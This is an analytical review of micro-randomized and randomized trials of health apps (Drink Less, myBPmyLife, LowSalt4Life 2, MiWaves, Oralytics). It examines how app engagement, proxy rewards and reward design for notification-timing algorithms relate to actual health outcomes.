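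An earlier trial, reported in *To Prompt or Not to Prompt?* (Bidargaddi, Almirall and colleagues, 2018), measured something closer to a useful activity. It followed 1,255 users of Jool, a commercial workplace well-being app, for 89 days. At most once a day, the app randomized each available user, with equal odds, to receive a tailored health tip or nothing. The outcome was whether users self-monitored within 24 hours by rating things like sleep, energy and eating on a scale from 0 to 100. A tip made this 3.9% more likely (risk ratio 1.039, 95% CI 1.01 to 1.08).

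Jool's result is best compared with Drink Less's 24-hour increase of 26%, since the 3.5-fold figure covers only one hour. Jool's stricter outcome probably explains little of the remaining gap, because users must complete the ratings before they can do anything else in the app. The type of message may matter more, since people can use a tip about meditation without opening the app but have to open it to act on a diary reminder. Jool's result also comes from a favorable sample, because the analysis excluded the 62% of users who did not have notifications enabled.

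### The effect on drinking

A separate trial tested whether Drink Less reduces alcohol consumption. Oldham, Beard and colleagues randomized 5,602 UK adults who wanted to drink less (*Effectiveness of a smartphone app (Drink Less) versus usual digital care*, 2024). They recommended that one group download the app and the other read the National Health Service's webpage on cutting down. At the start, the median participant reported drinking 63.5 units a week (a UK unit is 8 grams of alcohol), more than four times the official guideline of 14.

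About 20% of participants did not answer the survey six months later, and the result depends on how their missing answers are handled. In the preregistered primary analysis, which treated their drinking as unchanged, the app group drank 0.98 units a week less than the webpage group, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% CI from 2.67 less to 0.70 more). A second preregistered analysis used multiple imputation, which fills in missing answers with plausible values based on what is known about each person. In that analysis, the app group drank 2.00 units a week less, which was statistically significant (95% CI from 0.24 to 3.76 less).

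Oldham and colleagues consider the second analysis more appropriate because people who dropped out differed from the rest in education, occupation and income. Those differences are a good reason to doubt that their drinking stayed the same. But imputation can't fully correct for people who skipped the survey because they were still drinking heavily, and those who dropped out had higher AUDIT scores at the start. The app probably reduces drinking slightly, though the trial leaves real doubt. The trial detected no effect on heavy drinking episodes, alcohol-related problems, use of health services or quality of life.

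Median alcohol consumption roughly halved in both the app group and the comparison group. Without the comparison group, the drop of more than 30 units a week among app users would have looked like an effect of Drink Less.

### Does engagement explain the result?

The usual defense of engagement as a measure is that people cannot benefit from an app they never open. *A self-report measure of engagement with digital behavior change interventions (DBCIs)* describes some engagement as "logically necessary" for an app to work, and notes that several studies link more engagement with more behavior change. It also notes that the link could arise because people who are already succeeding use the app more, or because heavy users differ from light users to begin with. The 19,233 Drink Less records show some sign of the second explanation. At download, 28% of the users who kept opening the app were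 at risk of alcohol dependence, compared with 34% of those who left quickly.

The alcohol trial supports the defense on the first step, getting people to try the app. Garnett, Dinu and colleagues (2024) report in *Do engagement and behavioural mechanisms underpin the effectiveness of the Drink Less app?* that 67% of the app group downloaded it. If the third who didn't download it got no benefit, an average benefit of 2 units across the whole group means an average of 3 units per person who did. Persuading more people to try the app should therefore help.

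Much less evidence supports the idea that more use is better. Over six months, the median person who downloaded the app spent 32 minutes on it, spread over 13 days. Garnett and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Among people offered the app, they found no sign that the number of sessions, minutes, days of use or screens viewed mediated an effect on drinking. When they compared the two groups, whether people said they had used the recommended tool accounted for 0.25 units of the reduction, and how often they tracked their drinking accounted for 0.24, each only about a tenth of the total.

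These results don't prove that heavier use is useless. In the main analysis of the app group, people who said they had used the app did not drink detectably less than those who said they hadn't, so there was no clear effect for the amount of use to explain. The comparison between groups may also be biased, because randomization only determined who was offered the app. People chose whether to use it and track their drinking, and those who did may have been more likely to cut down anyway. Randomization therefore does not guarantee the method's key assumption, although Garnett and colleagues write that it satisfies it.

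One alternative is to aim for "effective engagement", which *Developing and Evaluating Digital Interventions to Promote Behavior Change in Health* defines as enough use to achieve the intended outcome. Some people may need a single long session that teaches a skill, while others may need brief prompts for years. Researchers have to measure the outcome as well as the use to find the right amount for each intervention. Even apparently adequate use does not guarantee a benefit. In *App-based skills training to reduce problem drinking among adult internet help-seekers* (2026), participants seemed to use both apps enough, but the skills-training app did not reduce drinking significantly more than the control app.

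Bell and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could use their trial's data to personalize the notifications. The results would depend heavily on the choice of reward, and two later systems, LowSalt4Life 2 and MiWaves, take app use as the reward. If the reward were whether the user opened the app within the hour, a contextual bandit would learn to send a message nearly every evening, because messages increased openings in every context the trial examined. That policy would closely resemble Drink Less's existing daily notification, under which 69% of users had disengaged by day 23. Bell and colleagues would rather send messages only when a user seems about to disengage. To learn to do that, an algorithm would need a reward measured over the following days or weeks.

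## myBPmyLife: from app use to blood pressure

Researchers measured Drink Less's effects on app openings and on drinking in separate trials. The myBPmyLife study measured app use, behavior and health in a single trial, so we can follow one intervention from the notification to the health outcome. The app encourages adults with high blood pressure to walk more and choose lower-sodium food.

The researchers enrolled 602 people from a university health system in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and a network of community clinics in nearby Flint. Everyone received a Fitbit smartwatch and a home blood pressure monitor. A random half also received the app for six months and could use it to set weekly goals, see their progress and look up lower-sodium alternatives to common foods. In *A Physical Activity and Diet Just‐in‐Time Adaptive Intervention to Reduce Blood Pressure*, Golbus, Jeganathan and colleagues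 (2024) report the results of this trial, whose primary outcome was the change in systolic blood pressure, the higher number in a reading.

The team ran a micro-randomized trial of the notifications within the app group. Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026) analyze it in *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*. Four times a day, the app randomly sent an activity notification (12.5% chance), a dietary notification (12.5%) or nothing (75%). That averages one notification a day, a third of the HeartSteps rate. The app tailored its messages to things like the time of day, the weather and the person's confidence in choosing lower-sodium food, but it did not learn from people's responses.

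The analysis covers 287 people and 187,517 decision points, or about 163 days per person. Only 19 of the 298 people assigned to the app withdrew, so dropout is a much smaller problem here than in the Drink Less notification trial.

### Seven measures of one program

The table shows what a reader might conclude from each measure alone. The ranges in parentheses are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Comparison | Result | Verdict from this measure alone |
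|---|---|---|---|
| App use within an hour | Dietary notification or not | 95.5% more (81% to 110% more) | Notifications work very well |
| Low-sodium searches within an hour | Dietary notification or not | 113% more (73% to 153% more) | Notifications get people to look for better food |
| Lower-sodium choices recorded within 24 hours | Dietary notification or not | 7% fewer (17% fewer to 4% more) | Notifications do not improve diet |
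| Steps within an hour | Activity notification or none | 1% more (2% fewer to 4% more) | Notifications do not increase walking |
| Daily steps at six months | Whole program or control | 489 more (22 to 956 more) | The program increases walking |
| Daily sodium at six months | Whole program or control | 285 mg less (108 to 462 mg less) | The program improves diet |
| Systolic blood pressure at six months | Whole program or control | No greater reduction | The program adds nothing to self-monitoring |

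Results for single notifications and for the whole program measure different effects, so they can differ without contradicting each other, but a reader who sees only some of them could easily be misled. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, reviewed 37 studies and listed the main trial and the micro-randomized trial separately. One entry shows a gain of 489 steps a day, and the other shows no significant overall effect. Neither includes a blood pressure result, because the review is about physical activity.

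### From searches to food choices

Golbus and colleagues analyzed app use and searches post hoc, meaning these measures were not in the original analysis plan. The effects are too large and too precisely estimated to be a fluke. But researchers who measure many things can usually find one that improved, and readers may mistake it for the result the trial was designed to test. The team had planned to test whether notifications improved food choices and steps, and neither improved.

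If people rarely open the app on their own, nearly doubling app use can also mean few extra openings. The effect on app use was largest at the start and shrank over the six months, but never disappeared. Golbus and colleagues suggest that people either got used to the notifications or learned to choose lower-sodium food without the app's help. As with HeartSteps, the shrinking effect could therefore mean that the intervention was failing or that it had succeeded.

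The team measured food choices by counting the lower-sodium choices people recorded in the app in the 24 hours after a decision point. Because notifications could overlap in that time, the team included only dietary notifications that were not followed by another within 24 hours. It compared them with decision points when the app sent no dietary notification, either then or in the next 24 hours.

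The 113% increase in searches covers one hour, while the 7% decrease in recorded choices covers a day, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. If someone records choices at a steady rate over 12 hours a day, doubling the rate for one of those hours would add only about 8% to the day's total. The confidence interval narrowly excludes an increase of that size. Recorded choices therefore probably did not rise in proportion to searches, but a daily gain of 2% or 3% remains possible.

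People may also have made better choices without recording them, such as looking up a lower-sodium soup and buying it but never logging it. The trial cannot test this directly, because its only other measure of diet is a questionnaire given at the start and after six months. Still, a notification that brings people into the app should increase recording, even among people who eat the same food as before. This makes the lack of any increase more informative than it would be if people logged their food somewhere else.

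As with Drink Less, a contextual bandit rewarded for app use in the next hour would learn to send a notification almost whenever it could. If it were rewarded for recorded food choices instead, the same data would push it slightly toward sending none.

### Why activity notifications did not increase steps

People took an average of 456 steps in the hour after a decision point, so even a 4% gain, the top of the confidence interval, would be only about 18 extra steps. The result barely changed when Golbus and colleagues excluded periods when people might not have been wearing the watch.

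HeartSteps had an average gain of 14% over half an hour, or about 7% over an hour if the gain does not continue into the second half, which is above the 4% limit here. But HeartSteps lasted only six weeks. If its response had stayed at zero after day 29, the average over the 173 days of this analysis would be about 2% over an hour, which fits the new result. People might therefore have responded to activity notifications for the first few weeks. Golbus and colleagues found no change over time when they fitted a quadratic curve, but a curve with a single bend could easily miss a response confined to the first of six months.

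The comparison also helps distinguish between two of the explanations for fading. Allowing for times when people weren't wearing their watches, the average person received about 0.4 activity notifications a day, or about 70 over the trial. HeartSteps users received roughly as many in 29 days. If the response faded only with the number of prompts, it should have lasted for most of the six months and averaged about 14% over an hour. Even if dietary notifications weakened the response just as fast, the average would be about 7%. The result excludes both figures. So either the response fades with time, as it would if novelty were wearing off, or these notifications never had much effect on these people.

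Golbus and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, since participants already averaged 7,408 steps a day before the program began. But the participants' rate of 456 steps an hour was slightly below the rate in HeartSteps, where people responded strongly at first, so there was room for more walking.

Comparing people who were more and less active at the start tests the ceiling explanation more directly. In the less active group, a notification raised the hourly step count by 4% (95% CI 0% to 8%; P = .03). This fits a ceiling effect, but it was one of four exploratory subgroup comparisons; the others were by age, gender and community. If notifications had no effect in any subgroup, four independent tests would still have about a 19% chance of producing at least one P value below .05. Even if the 4% is real, it comes to less than 10 extra steps a day at this rate of notifications.

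### Where the program's gains came from

The immediate effects of activity notifications can't explain the program's gain of 489 steps a day. The most optimistic estimate is about 7 steps a day, from 0.4 notifications a day at 18 steps each. For notifications to produce the whole gain, each one would have to add more than 1,200 steps after the first hour.

Notifications may have a delayed effect. A message at lunch might lead to a walk after dinner. The team could look for this by repeating the analysis with 24-hour step counts, since the watches recorded all day, and Golbus and colleagues recommend such measures for future studies. A slower effect would be harder to detect. If people gradually learn from notifications which foods are salty, or keep their step goal in mind because of them, they also benefit at moments without a notification, so the difference between moments with and without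 one stays near zero.

Comparing people who happened to get more notifications with those who got fewer would not help much either. Over 173 days, the app would randomly assign each person about 87 activity notifications, and nearly everyone would get between 70 and 104. Nobody who stayed for the whole trial got few enough to show what effect the app has without notifications.

Golbus and colleagues' other explanation is that the app itself produced the gains through its goals, self-monitoring and feedback. They suggest that the increase in app use may have contributed to the gains at six months, so notifications could still have helped by bringing people back to the app. The trial cannot test this because everyone with the app also got notifications, and the control group got neither. Comparing heavy and light users would not resolve this because, as in Drink Less, people who were already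 succeeding may have used the app more.

Yang and colleagues found some indirect support for the idea that adaptive prompts add little to an app. The JITAIs they reviewed tended to do better against usual care than against simpler digital tools. In one Dutch trial, people with a JITAI walked 202 fewer steps a day than people with an app that only counted steps, although the difference was not statistically significant. A direct test would give everyone the same app and randomize only the adaptive prompts, as in *LowSalt4Life*, another University of Michigan trial (listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva).

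### Why blood pressure did not follow

Eating less sodium and exercising more are known to lower blood pressure, yet the app group's systolic pressure did not fall more than the control group's. One possible reason is that the changes in behavior were too small. The extra 489 steps are about five minutes of walking, and the lower end of the confidence interval is only 22 steps. The sodium reduction is about 9% of the app group's reported starting intake and would leave the average person at roughly 2,800 mg a day, well above the World Health Organization's recommended limit of 2,000 mg. Rubick, Dorsch and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *Daily Dietary Sodium Intake Among Clinical Trial Participants* that a cut of 400 mg a day would noticeably reduce heart disease and deaths across a population, but such a benefit can be hard to detect among a few hundred people.

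The true reduction in sodium may also be smaller than 285 mg. The figure comes from a 26-item questionnaire about what people ate in the previous 24 hours, and participants knew which group they were in. The app group had spent six months hearing about lower-sodium food, so they may have remembered or reported their meals more favorably. Urine tests would have provided a check that didn't rely on people's answers. The step count is more trustworthy in this respect because a device recorded it.

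A third possibility is that the control group also improved. According to Syfrah, a website that reproduces the trial's registry entry, the control group received a smartwatch, a blood pressure monitor, a schedule for using it, and instructions for installing publicly available activity and diet apps. The trial therefore tested what myBPmyLife adds to these tools, which is a harder test than comparing it with nothing.

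Earlier studies differ on how much self-monitoring helps. Golbus and colleagues describe the BP Home trial, in which more than 2,000 patients measured their blood pressure with either a standard monitor or one connected to a smartphone app. Systolic pressure fell by more than 10 mm Hg in both groups, with no significant difference between them. But people often join such trials when their readings are unusually high, so some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. Golbus and colleagues also cite a pooled analysis of 15 studies, which found that self-monitoring alone had no effect at 12 months. It worked better when combined with more intensive support, such as lifestyle counseling or systematic changes to medication. The myBPmyLife program did not manage medication, which may have limited its effect.

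Finally, participants had only mildly raised blood pressure at the start, which left less room for improvement. The researchers could test this explanation with their existing data by checking whether the program had a larger effect on people whose starting pressure was higher.

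## LowSalt4Life 2 and MiWaves: app use as the reward

In myBPmyLife, Golbus and colleagues found that dietary notifications sent at random nearly doubled app use without a detectable improvement in recorded food choices. LowSalt4Life 2 and MiWaves instead used algorithms that learned when a prompt was likely to increase app use. LowSalt4Life 2 aimed to reduce salt intake and MiWaves to reduce cannabis use, and both teams chose app use as a proxy for those goals.

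### How LowSalt4Life 2 works

LowSalt4Life is an app that helps adults with high blood pressure find lower-salt food. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, its second trial enrolled 410 people. The team randomized them in two stages:

1. At the start, half got the app alone and half got the app with notifications. When the phone's location showed that someone in the notification group had arrived at a grocery store or restaurant, the app sent a notification with 80% probability.
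2. After two months, half of the notification group stayed on the 80% rule. For the other half, a contextual bandit using Thompson sampling took over and set the probability.

Each arrival is a decision point, and Gonzalez and colleagues expected only two to four per person each week. The bandit's context includes the time of day, the weather and whether the person has opened the app in the past week. The reward is 1 if the person opens the app within 30 minutes of the decision point and 0 otherwise. As in HeartSteps, the 30-minute window is a compromise between giving people time to respond and leaving out unrelated activity.

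The team updated each person's probabilities only twice, after two months and after four. Data arrived slowly, and each update needed a lot of computing power.

### Why the team chose app openings

The team wanted to increase low-salt choices, but had no good way to measure them within minutes of a prompt. Gonzalez and colleagues decided against asking people what they chose, because the questions would be a burden, many would go unanswered, and the answers might not match what people ate. Laboratory tests could not measure the effect of a single prompt soon enough, and no sensor detects a low-salt choice.

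Salt intake is hard to measure even over several weeks. *Effects of a Novel Contextual Just-In-Time Mobile App Intervention (LowSalt4Life)* reports an eight-week pilot trial of the app. Sodium intake fell more in the app group than in the control group according to a food questionnaire and an estimate from spot urine samples. But the groups did not differ significantly in 24-hour urinary sodium or in sodium intake based on what people recalled eating over 24 hours.

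App openings avoid these difficulties and are a plausible proxy early in the trial, when someone who isn't used to thinking about salt may well need to look up a dish before choosing it. Gonzalez and colleagues call the reward a proxy and warn other designers not to confuse it with the behavior they want.

### When success lowers the reward

The reward, app use, can fall because someone has learned to choose low-salt food without the app. Gonzalez and colleagues expect this to become a problem by the final month. The algorithm may then send these people too few prompts, even though reminders could still help them keep the habit.

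These invented averages show how this could happen:

| | Opens app, no prompt | Opens app, prompt | Low-salt choice, no prompt | Low-salt choice, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3, still learning | 10% | 40% | 20% | 45% |
| Month 6, has learned | 5% | 6% | 80% | 85% |
| Month 6, has given up | 5% | 6% | 20% | 21% |

For people who have learned, low-salt choices after a prompt rise from 45% to 85%, while the reward falls from 40% to 6%.

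Suppose the algorithm estimates the gain in openings correctly, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In month 3 the gain is 30 points, so nearly every random draw favors a prompt, and the algorithm sends one with 95% probability, its upper limit. In month 6 the gain is 1 point, and only 58% of draws favor a prompt. People who have learned therefore get 37 fewer prompts per 100 visits and make about two fewer low-salt choices. The loss is small, since 100 visits take about eight months at three visits a week.

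People who have given up produce the same app data, so the algorithm treats them the same way. They may need a different kind of message or help from a person, but the algorithm can't detect that from the reward.

The algorithm could also make the opposite mistake. It sends fewer prompts in month 6 because its estimate of their effect on openings is uncertain, but more data would make that estimate more precise. If the standard deviation shrank to 0.5 points, about 98% of draws would favor a prompt, and the algorithm would return to its 95% limit. It would then prompt people on nearly every shopping trip to gain one extra opening per 100 visits. Because the reward subtracts nothing for sending a prompt, a tiny but precisely estimated gain leads to as many prompts as a large one.

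One person's success can also affect someone else's prompts. The algorithm pools data across participants and allows the response to differ between months 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. At the four-month update, a participant has no data from months 5 and 6, so the algorithm can only estimate how the response changes in those months from people who enrolled earlier. If many of them stopped needing the app, the algorithm may send fewer prompts to a later participant who still needs it.

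Gonzalez and colleagues were concerned about habituation and burden, so they accepted the risk of sending too few prompts late in the trial. That is reasonable for people who have learned to choose low-salt food but harder to defend for people who have given up. The team can't tell from app openings how many people are in each group.

### What LowSalt4Life 2 can show

The trial is complete, but the team does not appear to have published its results as of early December 2026. The main results will not show whether app openings were a good reward. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the primary and secondary outcomes cover the first two months, before the bandit starts making decisions.

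Those results should still show whether notifications add anything to an app, a question that both myBPmyLife and the pilot left open. *Patient and Clinician Attitudes Toward Mobile Health Apps* credits the pilot's reduction in sodium to the notifications, but the control group had no app, so the app's other features could have produced the whole difference.

Judging the bandit would require comparing the roughly 100 people whose prompts it controlled with the roughly 100 who stayed on the 80% rule. This comparison falls in the last four months, when the trial collects only exploratory data. If the bandit's group opened the app more often but ate just as much salt, app use would be a poor reward. But with groups this small, the trial could easily miss a modest difference in salt intake.

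After the trial, Gonzalez and colleagues plan to examine whether the proxy was suitable. If they have sodium measurements from the later months, it would be useful to look at people whose app use declined. Those who were eating less salt had probably learned to manage without the app, while those whose intake had not changed had probably given up.

### MiWaves: rewarding check-ins

MiWaves is an app for people aged 18 to 25 who use cannabis at least three times a week and have some motivation to change. Every morning and evening, it prompts them to complete a check-in about their cannabis use, sleep and stress. After each check-in, or once the time for it has passed, an algorithm determines whether the app sends a message, such as advice on managing stress. The app picks the message at random.

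The algorithm made decisions for 122 people, each for 30 days, between March and May 2024. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, define its reward as a score from 0 to 3:

| Score | What the participant did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Did not open the app or complete the check-in |
| 1 | Browsed the app for more than 10 seconds but did not complete the check-in |
| 2 | Completed the check-in and reported not thinking about or using any idea from the app's messages |
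| 3 | Completed the check-in and reported thinking about or using such an idea |

The score comes from the check-in after the message, about half a day later, which gives people more time to act than the 30 minutes in LowSalt4Life 2. A message that annoys someone into skipping that check-in lowers the reward.

Ghosh and colleagues leave cannabis use out of the score on the stated assumption that people who engage more with the program will use less cannabis. A participant can earn 120 of a possible 180 points by completing every check-in, even while reporting cannabis use each time and ignoring all the advice. Someone who quits cannabis in the second week and deletes the app earns nothing from then on.

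Even the third point only partly measures coping. The check-in asks about ideas from the app's messages, so each message gives people another idea to say yes to. Messages could therefore raise the score among people who would have coped just as well without them.

Unlike the LowSalt4Life 2 team, the MiWaves team collected frequent reports of the behavior it wanted to change. The algorithm uses these reports as context when it decides whether to send a message, but its reward is engagement. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *reBandit* that they chose engagement because researchers need it to assess the intervention's effectiveness after the study.

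A reward based on reported cannabis use would also have problems. It would be missing whenever someone skipped a check-in, and an algorithm could increase it by sending messages that make people reluctant to admit using cannabis.

### What the simulations tested

Before the MiWaves trial, the team tested the algorithm on simulated people, using data from 42 participants in an earlier study, SARA. SARA's messages encouraged people the same age as MiWaves participants to complete surveys about substance use, and had little effect. When the simulated messages were just as weak, the algorithm averaged 128.5 points per person, compared with 127.8 for sending messages at random half the time. When everyone strongly habituated to messages, the algorithm averaged 119.6 points and random sending averaged 110.3. So most of the algorithm's advantage probably came from sending fewer messages.

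That version of the algorithm subtracted a penalty from the score for each message, to represent burden that shows up later. Ghosh and colleagues report that the deployed algorithm learns from the 0-to-3 score without that penalty. It still favors not sending: when it estimates with high confidence that a message would make no difference to the score, it sends one about 30% of the time. It always keeps the probability of sending between 20% and 80%.

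The simulations could not test the assumption that engagement lowers cannabis use, because each person's cannabis use in the simulator follows their record from SARA, regardless of what the app does or how much they engage with it.

### Has anyone tested the assumption?

The MiWaves pilot trial has not tested it either. Its registry entry, *An App to Reduce Cannabis Use Among Emerging Adults* (2023), lists two primary outcomes, the share of consenting participants who downloaded the app and the share who rated it positively. The trial protocol, *A mobile health intervention for emerging adults with regular cannabis use* (2024), lists behavioral outcomes as exploratory. The team posted results in June 2025, according to Syfrah.

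Everyone in the trial got the app, so even a large drop in cannabis use would be hard to interpret. In the Drink Less trial, median drinking roughly halved in the comparison group too.

Because the algorithm randomized the messages, the team can estimate whether a message changes how much cannabis people report using at the next check-in. But people report their use only when they complete the check-in. Suppose people tend to skip check-ins after heavy use, and a message persuades some of them to respond. Reported use would then rise even if actual use stayed the same. The protocol also includes weekly surveys and a follow-up after two months, which depend less on daily app use. These measures would be most informative in a trial with a control group.

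*It felt more real* (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) analyzed user survey answers from 112 of the 122 participants, which are the best available evidence on how people responded. The survey did not ask about self-awareness, yet 34 people wrote that the app had made them more aware of their behavior. One said the check-ins "forced me to confront how much weed I was smoking" and led them to cut down.

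These comments give the assumption some support, because they suggest that a check-in can itself help people change. But about two-thirds of those who answered the open questions did not mention greater awareness. In Drink Less, how often people tracked their drinking accounted for only about a tenth of the app's estimated effect. People also credited their awareness mostly to the check-ins and to graphs of their own data. Everyone had these, and the algorithm controlled only the messages.

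Opinions of the messages were more mixed. On average, people thought the number of messages was about right, and 73% reported none at inconvenient times. Some found the advice helpful, while others called it random or condescending, and one person said some messages "made me feel guilty for my habits." The reward reflects that kind of discomfort only if it makes people use the app less.

This could matter more in later versions, because Ghosh and colleagues want to personalize the content of the messages and favor ones that take little effort. If an algorithm chose the content using the same reward, it would favor whatever kept people checking in, so it might choose a pleasant message that changes nothing over one that gets someone to think hard about their cannabis use.

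### When app use is a reasonable reward

The main argument for using app use as the reward is that it gives an algorithm plenty of data with little effort from the user. LowSalt4Life 2 records every reward without users having to answer questions. MiWaves uses check-in questions, but a skipped check-in still gets a score, so all 7,320 planned decision points (122 people, 60 each) can have a reward. Ghosh and colleagues report a 77% engagement rate with check-ins. If that means people completed 77% of them, a reward based on reported cannabis use would have been missing about 1,700 times.

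Both teams also state their assumption openly, which makes it easier for other researchers to check. But the algorithm keeps increasing app use whether or not the assumption is true, so someone has to check it while there is still time to change the reward.

LowSalt4Life 2 could do this without asking about every meal. If the app asked one question about food choices after a random tenth of visits, a person who makes three visits a week would get a question roughly once every three weeks. Over four months, 100 such people would get about 500 questions. The answers would be too few to guide each prompt, and some would be inaccurate, but they could help show whether people who no longer open the app are still choosing low-salt food.

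Another option is to measure engagement for longer. SAHELI, a maternal health project in India, uses an algorithm to decide who gets a live service call. In a field trial described in *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), the calls stopped after six weeks, but the researchers kept tracking participants' engagement with the program. Engagement is still a proxy for health, but with longer tracking, a call that raises it only briefly counts for much less than one that keeps someone involved. Longer tracking would not solve the problem in LowSalt4Life 2, where the people who have learned the most may be the first to stop using the app.

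## Oralytics: a capped reward with a charge for burden

LowSalt4Life 2 rewards app use partly because low-salt choices are hard to record. Tooth brushing is easier to record. Oralytics, an app for adults at risk of dental disease, works with an electric toothbrush that records each session, so its algorithm can learn from the behavior itself.

The app has two decision points a day, tied to the person's usual morning and evening brushing times. According to the first trial's registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)* (2022), each prompt offers a small gift, a donation to a charity of the person's choice, or intriguing information about oral health. *Developing Message Strategies to Engage Racial and Ethnic Minority Groups* describes the gift as 50 cents, which people collect by tapping the message, whether or not they brush.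 A reward based on app use would count that tap as a success, but the Oralytics algorithm gets no reward for it unless the person also brushes.

### Brushing quality and its cap

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define brushing quality after a decision point as

$$Q=\min(B-P,\;180).$$

$B$ is the number of seconds the person brushes and $P$ is the number of seconds they press too hard. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 110. A missed session scores 0.

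Dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds. Because the reward is capped at 180, brushing for longer than three minutes adds nothing to it. In one earlier toothbrush study, the highest score for a session was 473. Without a cap, that session would be worth almost four sessions of the recommended length.

With a cap, excess brushing earns no extra reward but also no penalty. Someone who brushes for four minutes, pressing too hard for one of them, still scores the maximum of 180.

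The level of the cap also matters. Two 80-second sessions add up to 160, while one three-minute session and one missed session add up to 180. So $Q$ ranks skipping every other session above brushing slightly too briefly twice a day. A cap of 120 would reverse that order, because the three-minute session would then score only 120.

$Q$ also doesn't measure which teeth people brush, so two minutes spent entirely on the front teeth score as well as two minutes spread evenly. The team considered measuring how evenly people brushed the four quadrants of the mouth, but the toothbrush captured this in only about 82% of sessions because people had to stand close to its dock. The trial's registered primary outcome is a broader score for following the "2x2x4" routine, which means brushing twice a day, for two minutes, in all four quadrants.

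### The charge for burden

The algorithm learns from a reward $R$, which is brushing quality minus a charge $C$ for sending a prompt:

$$R=Q-C,\qquad C=\begin{cases}80\cdot\mathbf 1[\bar B>111]\,\mathbf 1[\bar A>0.5]+40\cdot\mathbf 1[\bar A>0.8] & \text{if the app sends a prompt}\\ 0 & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The term $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. $\bar B$ is the person's average brushing quality over the past 14 decision points, or one week. $\bar A$ is the share of those decision points at which the app sent a prompt. Both averages give more weight to recent decision points, so the latest counts for 11% and the oldest for 4%.

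Experts on the team chose the thresholds. The 111 seconds is the median brushing time in an earlier study of 32 people, with sessions over 120 seconds counted as 120. The experts expected people who already brush well to find prompts annoying sooner, so the charge for them begins when they have had prompts at more than about half of recent decision points. For everyone else it begins at about 80%. A good brusher above 80% incurs both charges, for a total of 120. *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the final design, which uses the weights of 80 and 40.

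Suppose someone averages 120 seconds, and a prompt would raise their next session from 120 to 135:

| Past week | $\bar A$ | Charge | $R$ with a prompt | $R$ without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few prompts | 0.3 | 0 | 135 | 120 |
| Many prompts | 0.7 | 80 | 55 | 120 |
| Prompts almost every time | 0.9 | 120 | 15 | 120 |

Sending a prompt gives the higher reward after the quiet week, but sending nothing does after either of the busier weeks, even though the prompt would still improve brushing by 15 seconds. For someone who averages only 60 seconds, a prompt with the same benefit would still be worthwhile at 0.7, because the first charge applies only to good brushers. At 0.9, the charge of 40 would exceed that benefit.

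In the team's simulations, a prompt improved brushing quality by about 8 to 19 seconds on average. Either charge is far larger than that, so it almost rules out prompts in the states where it applies. The algorithm learns about the charges only through past rewards, to which it fits a linear model using the time of day, $\bar B$, $\bar A$ and whether the person opened the app the day before. A linear model cannot represent a charge that jumps from 0 to 80 at a threshold, so the estimated benefit of a prompt falls gradually as $\bar B$ and $\bar A$ rise, even below the thresholds.

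This reward also works better than app use when someone no longer needs help. In LowSalt4Life 2, the reward falls when someone learns to manage without the app. In Oralytics, a person who brushes well without prompts still scores highly on $Q$, and the charge lowers the reward if the algorithm prompts them too often.

### How the charge stands in for the future

The algorithm is a contextual bandit, so without the charge it would ignore later effects. The team decided against an algorithm that plans ahead, because 140 noisy decision points per person are too few to learn those effects reliably.

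The charge is meant to give the bandit a rough version of the planner's decision rule. The argument has four steps.

1. Let $V(s)$ be the total brushing quality that the app can expect from state $s$ onward if it makes the best possible choices. The Bellman equation says that the value of an option is its immediate result plus the value of the state it leads to. Writing $a=1$ for a prompt and $a=0$ for none,

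$$\text{value}(s,a)=E[Q_t\mid s,a]+\delta\,E[V(S_{t+1})\mid s,a],$$

where $\delta$ is a discount factor that can give later brushing less weight.

2. The planner should send a prompt when $\text{value}(s,1)$ is greater than $\text{value}(s,0)$. Moving the terms about the future to the right-hand side gives

$$E[Q_t\mid s,1]-E[Q_t\mid s,0]>\eta(s),$$

$$\eta(s)=\delta\,\big(E[V(S_{t+1})\mid s,0]-E[V(S_{t+1})\mid s,1]\big).$$

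The left side is the immediate gain from a prompt. The right side, $\eta(s)$, is the future brushing quality lost by sending it now.

3. An ordinary bandit assumes that its choices do not affect future states, so it sets $\eta(s)$ to zero and sends a prompt whenever the immediate gain is positive.

4. A bandit that learns from $R$ subtracts $C(s)$ from the result of a prompt and nothing from the result of no prompt. It therefore sends one when

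$$E[Q_t\mid s,1]-E[Q_t\mid s,0]>C(s).$$

This is the planner's rule with $C(s)$ in place of $\eta(s)$. The bandit would make the same choices as the planner if $C(s)$ equaled $\eta(s)$ in every state and the bandit estimated the immediate gain correctly.

Suppose each prompt adds 15 seconds and the app will send seven more in the coming week. If one extra prompt now would make all seven useless, $\eta$ is 105 (ignoring the discount), and the app should hold back. If the extra prompt would weaken them by only a tenth, $\eta$ is about 10, and the app should send it. With a charge of 80, the app would hold back in both cases, which is wrong in the second.

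The second version of HeartSteps also subtracts an estimate of future harm, based on its dosage score. It recalculates that estimate from incoming data, while the Oralytics team fixed the formula for $C$ before the trial. A fixed formula gives the algorithm less to learn, but if the formula is wrong, the algorithm can't use brushing data to correct it. $C$ also can't be negative. If a prompt helps someone form a habit, it increases their future brushing, and the correct value of $C$ would be below zero.

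### Training on $R$, judging by $Q$

Trella and colleagues call $R$ the surrogate reward and $Q$ the true target. The algorithm learns from $R$, but the team compares versions of it by the total $Q$ each achieves.

Comparing versions by their own $R$ would have favored removing the charge. If two versions send the same prompts and get the same brushing, the one without a charge has the higher $R$ because nothing is subtracted. $Q$ is defined the same way for every version, so the team can use it to check whether a charge improves brushing.

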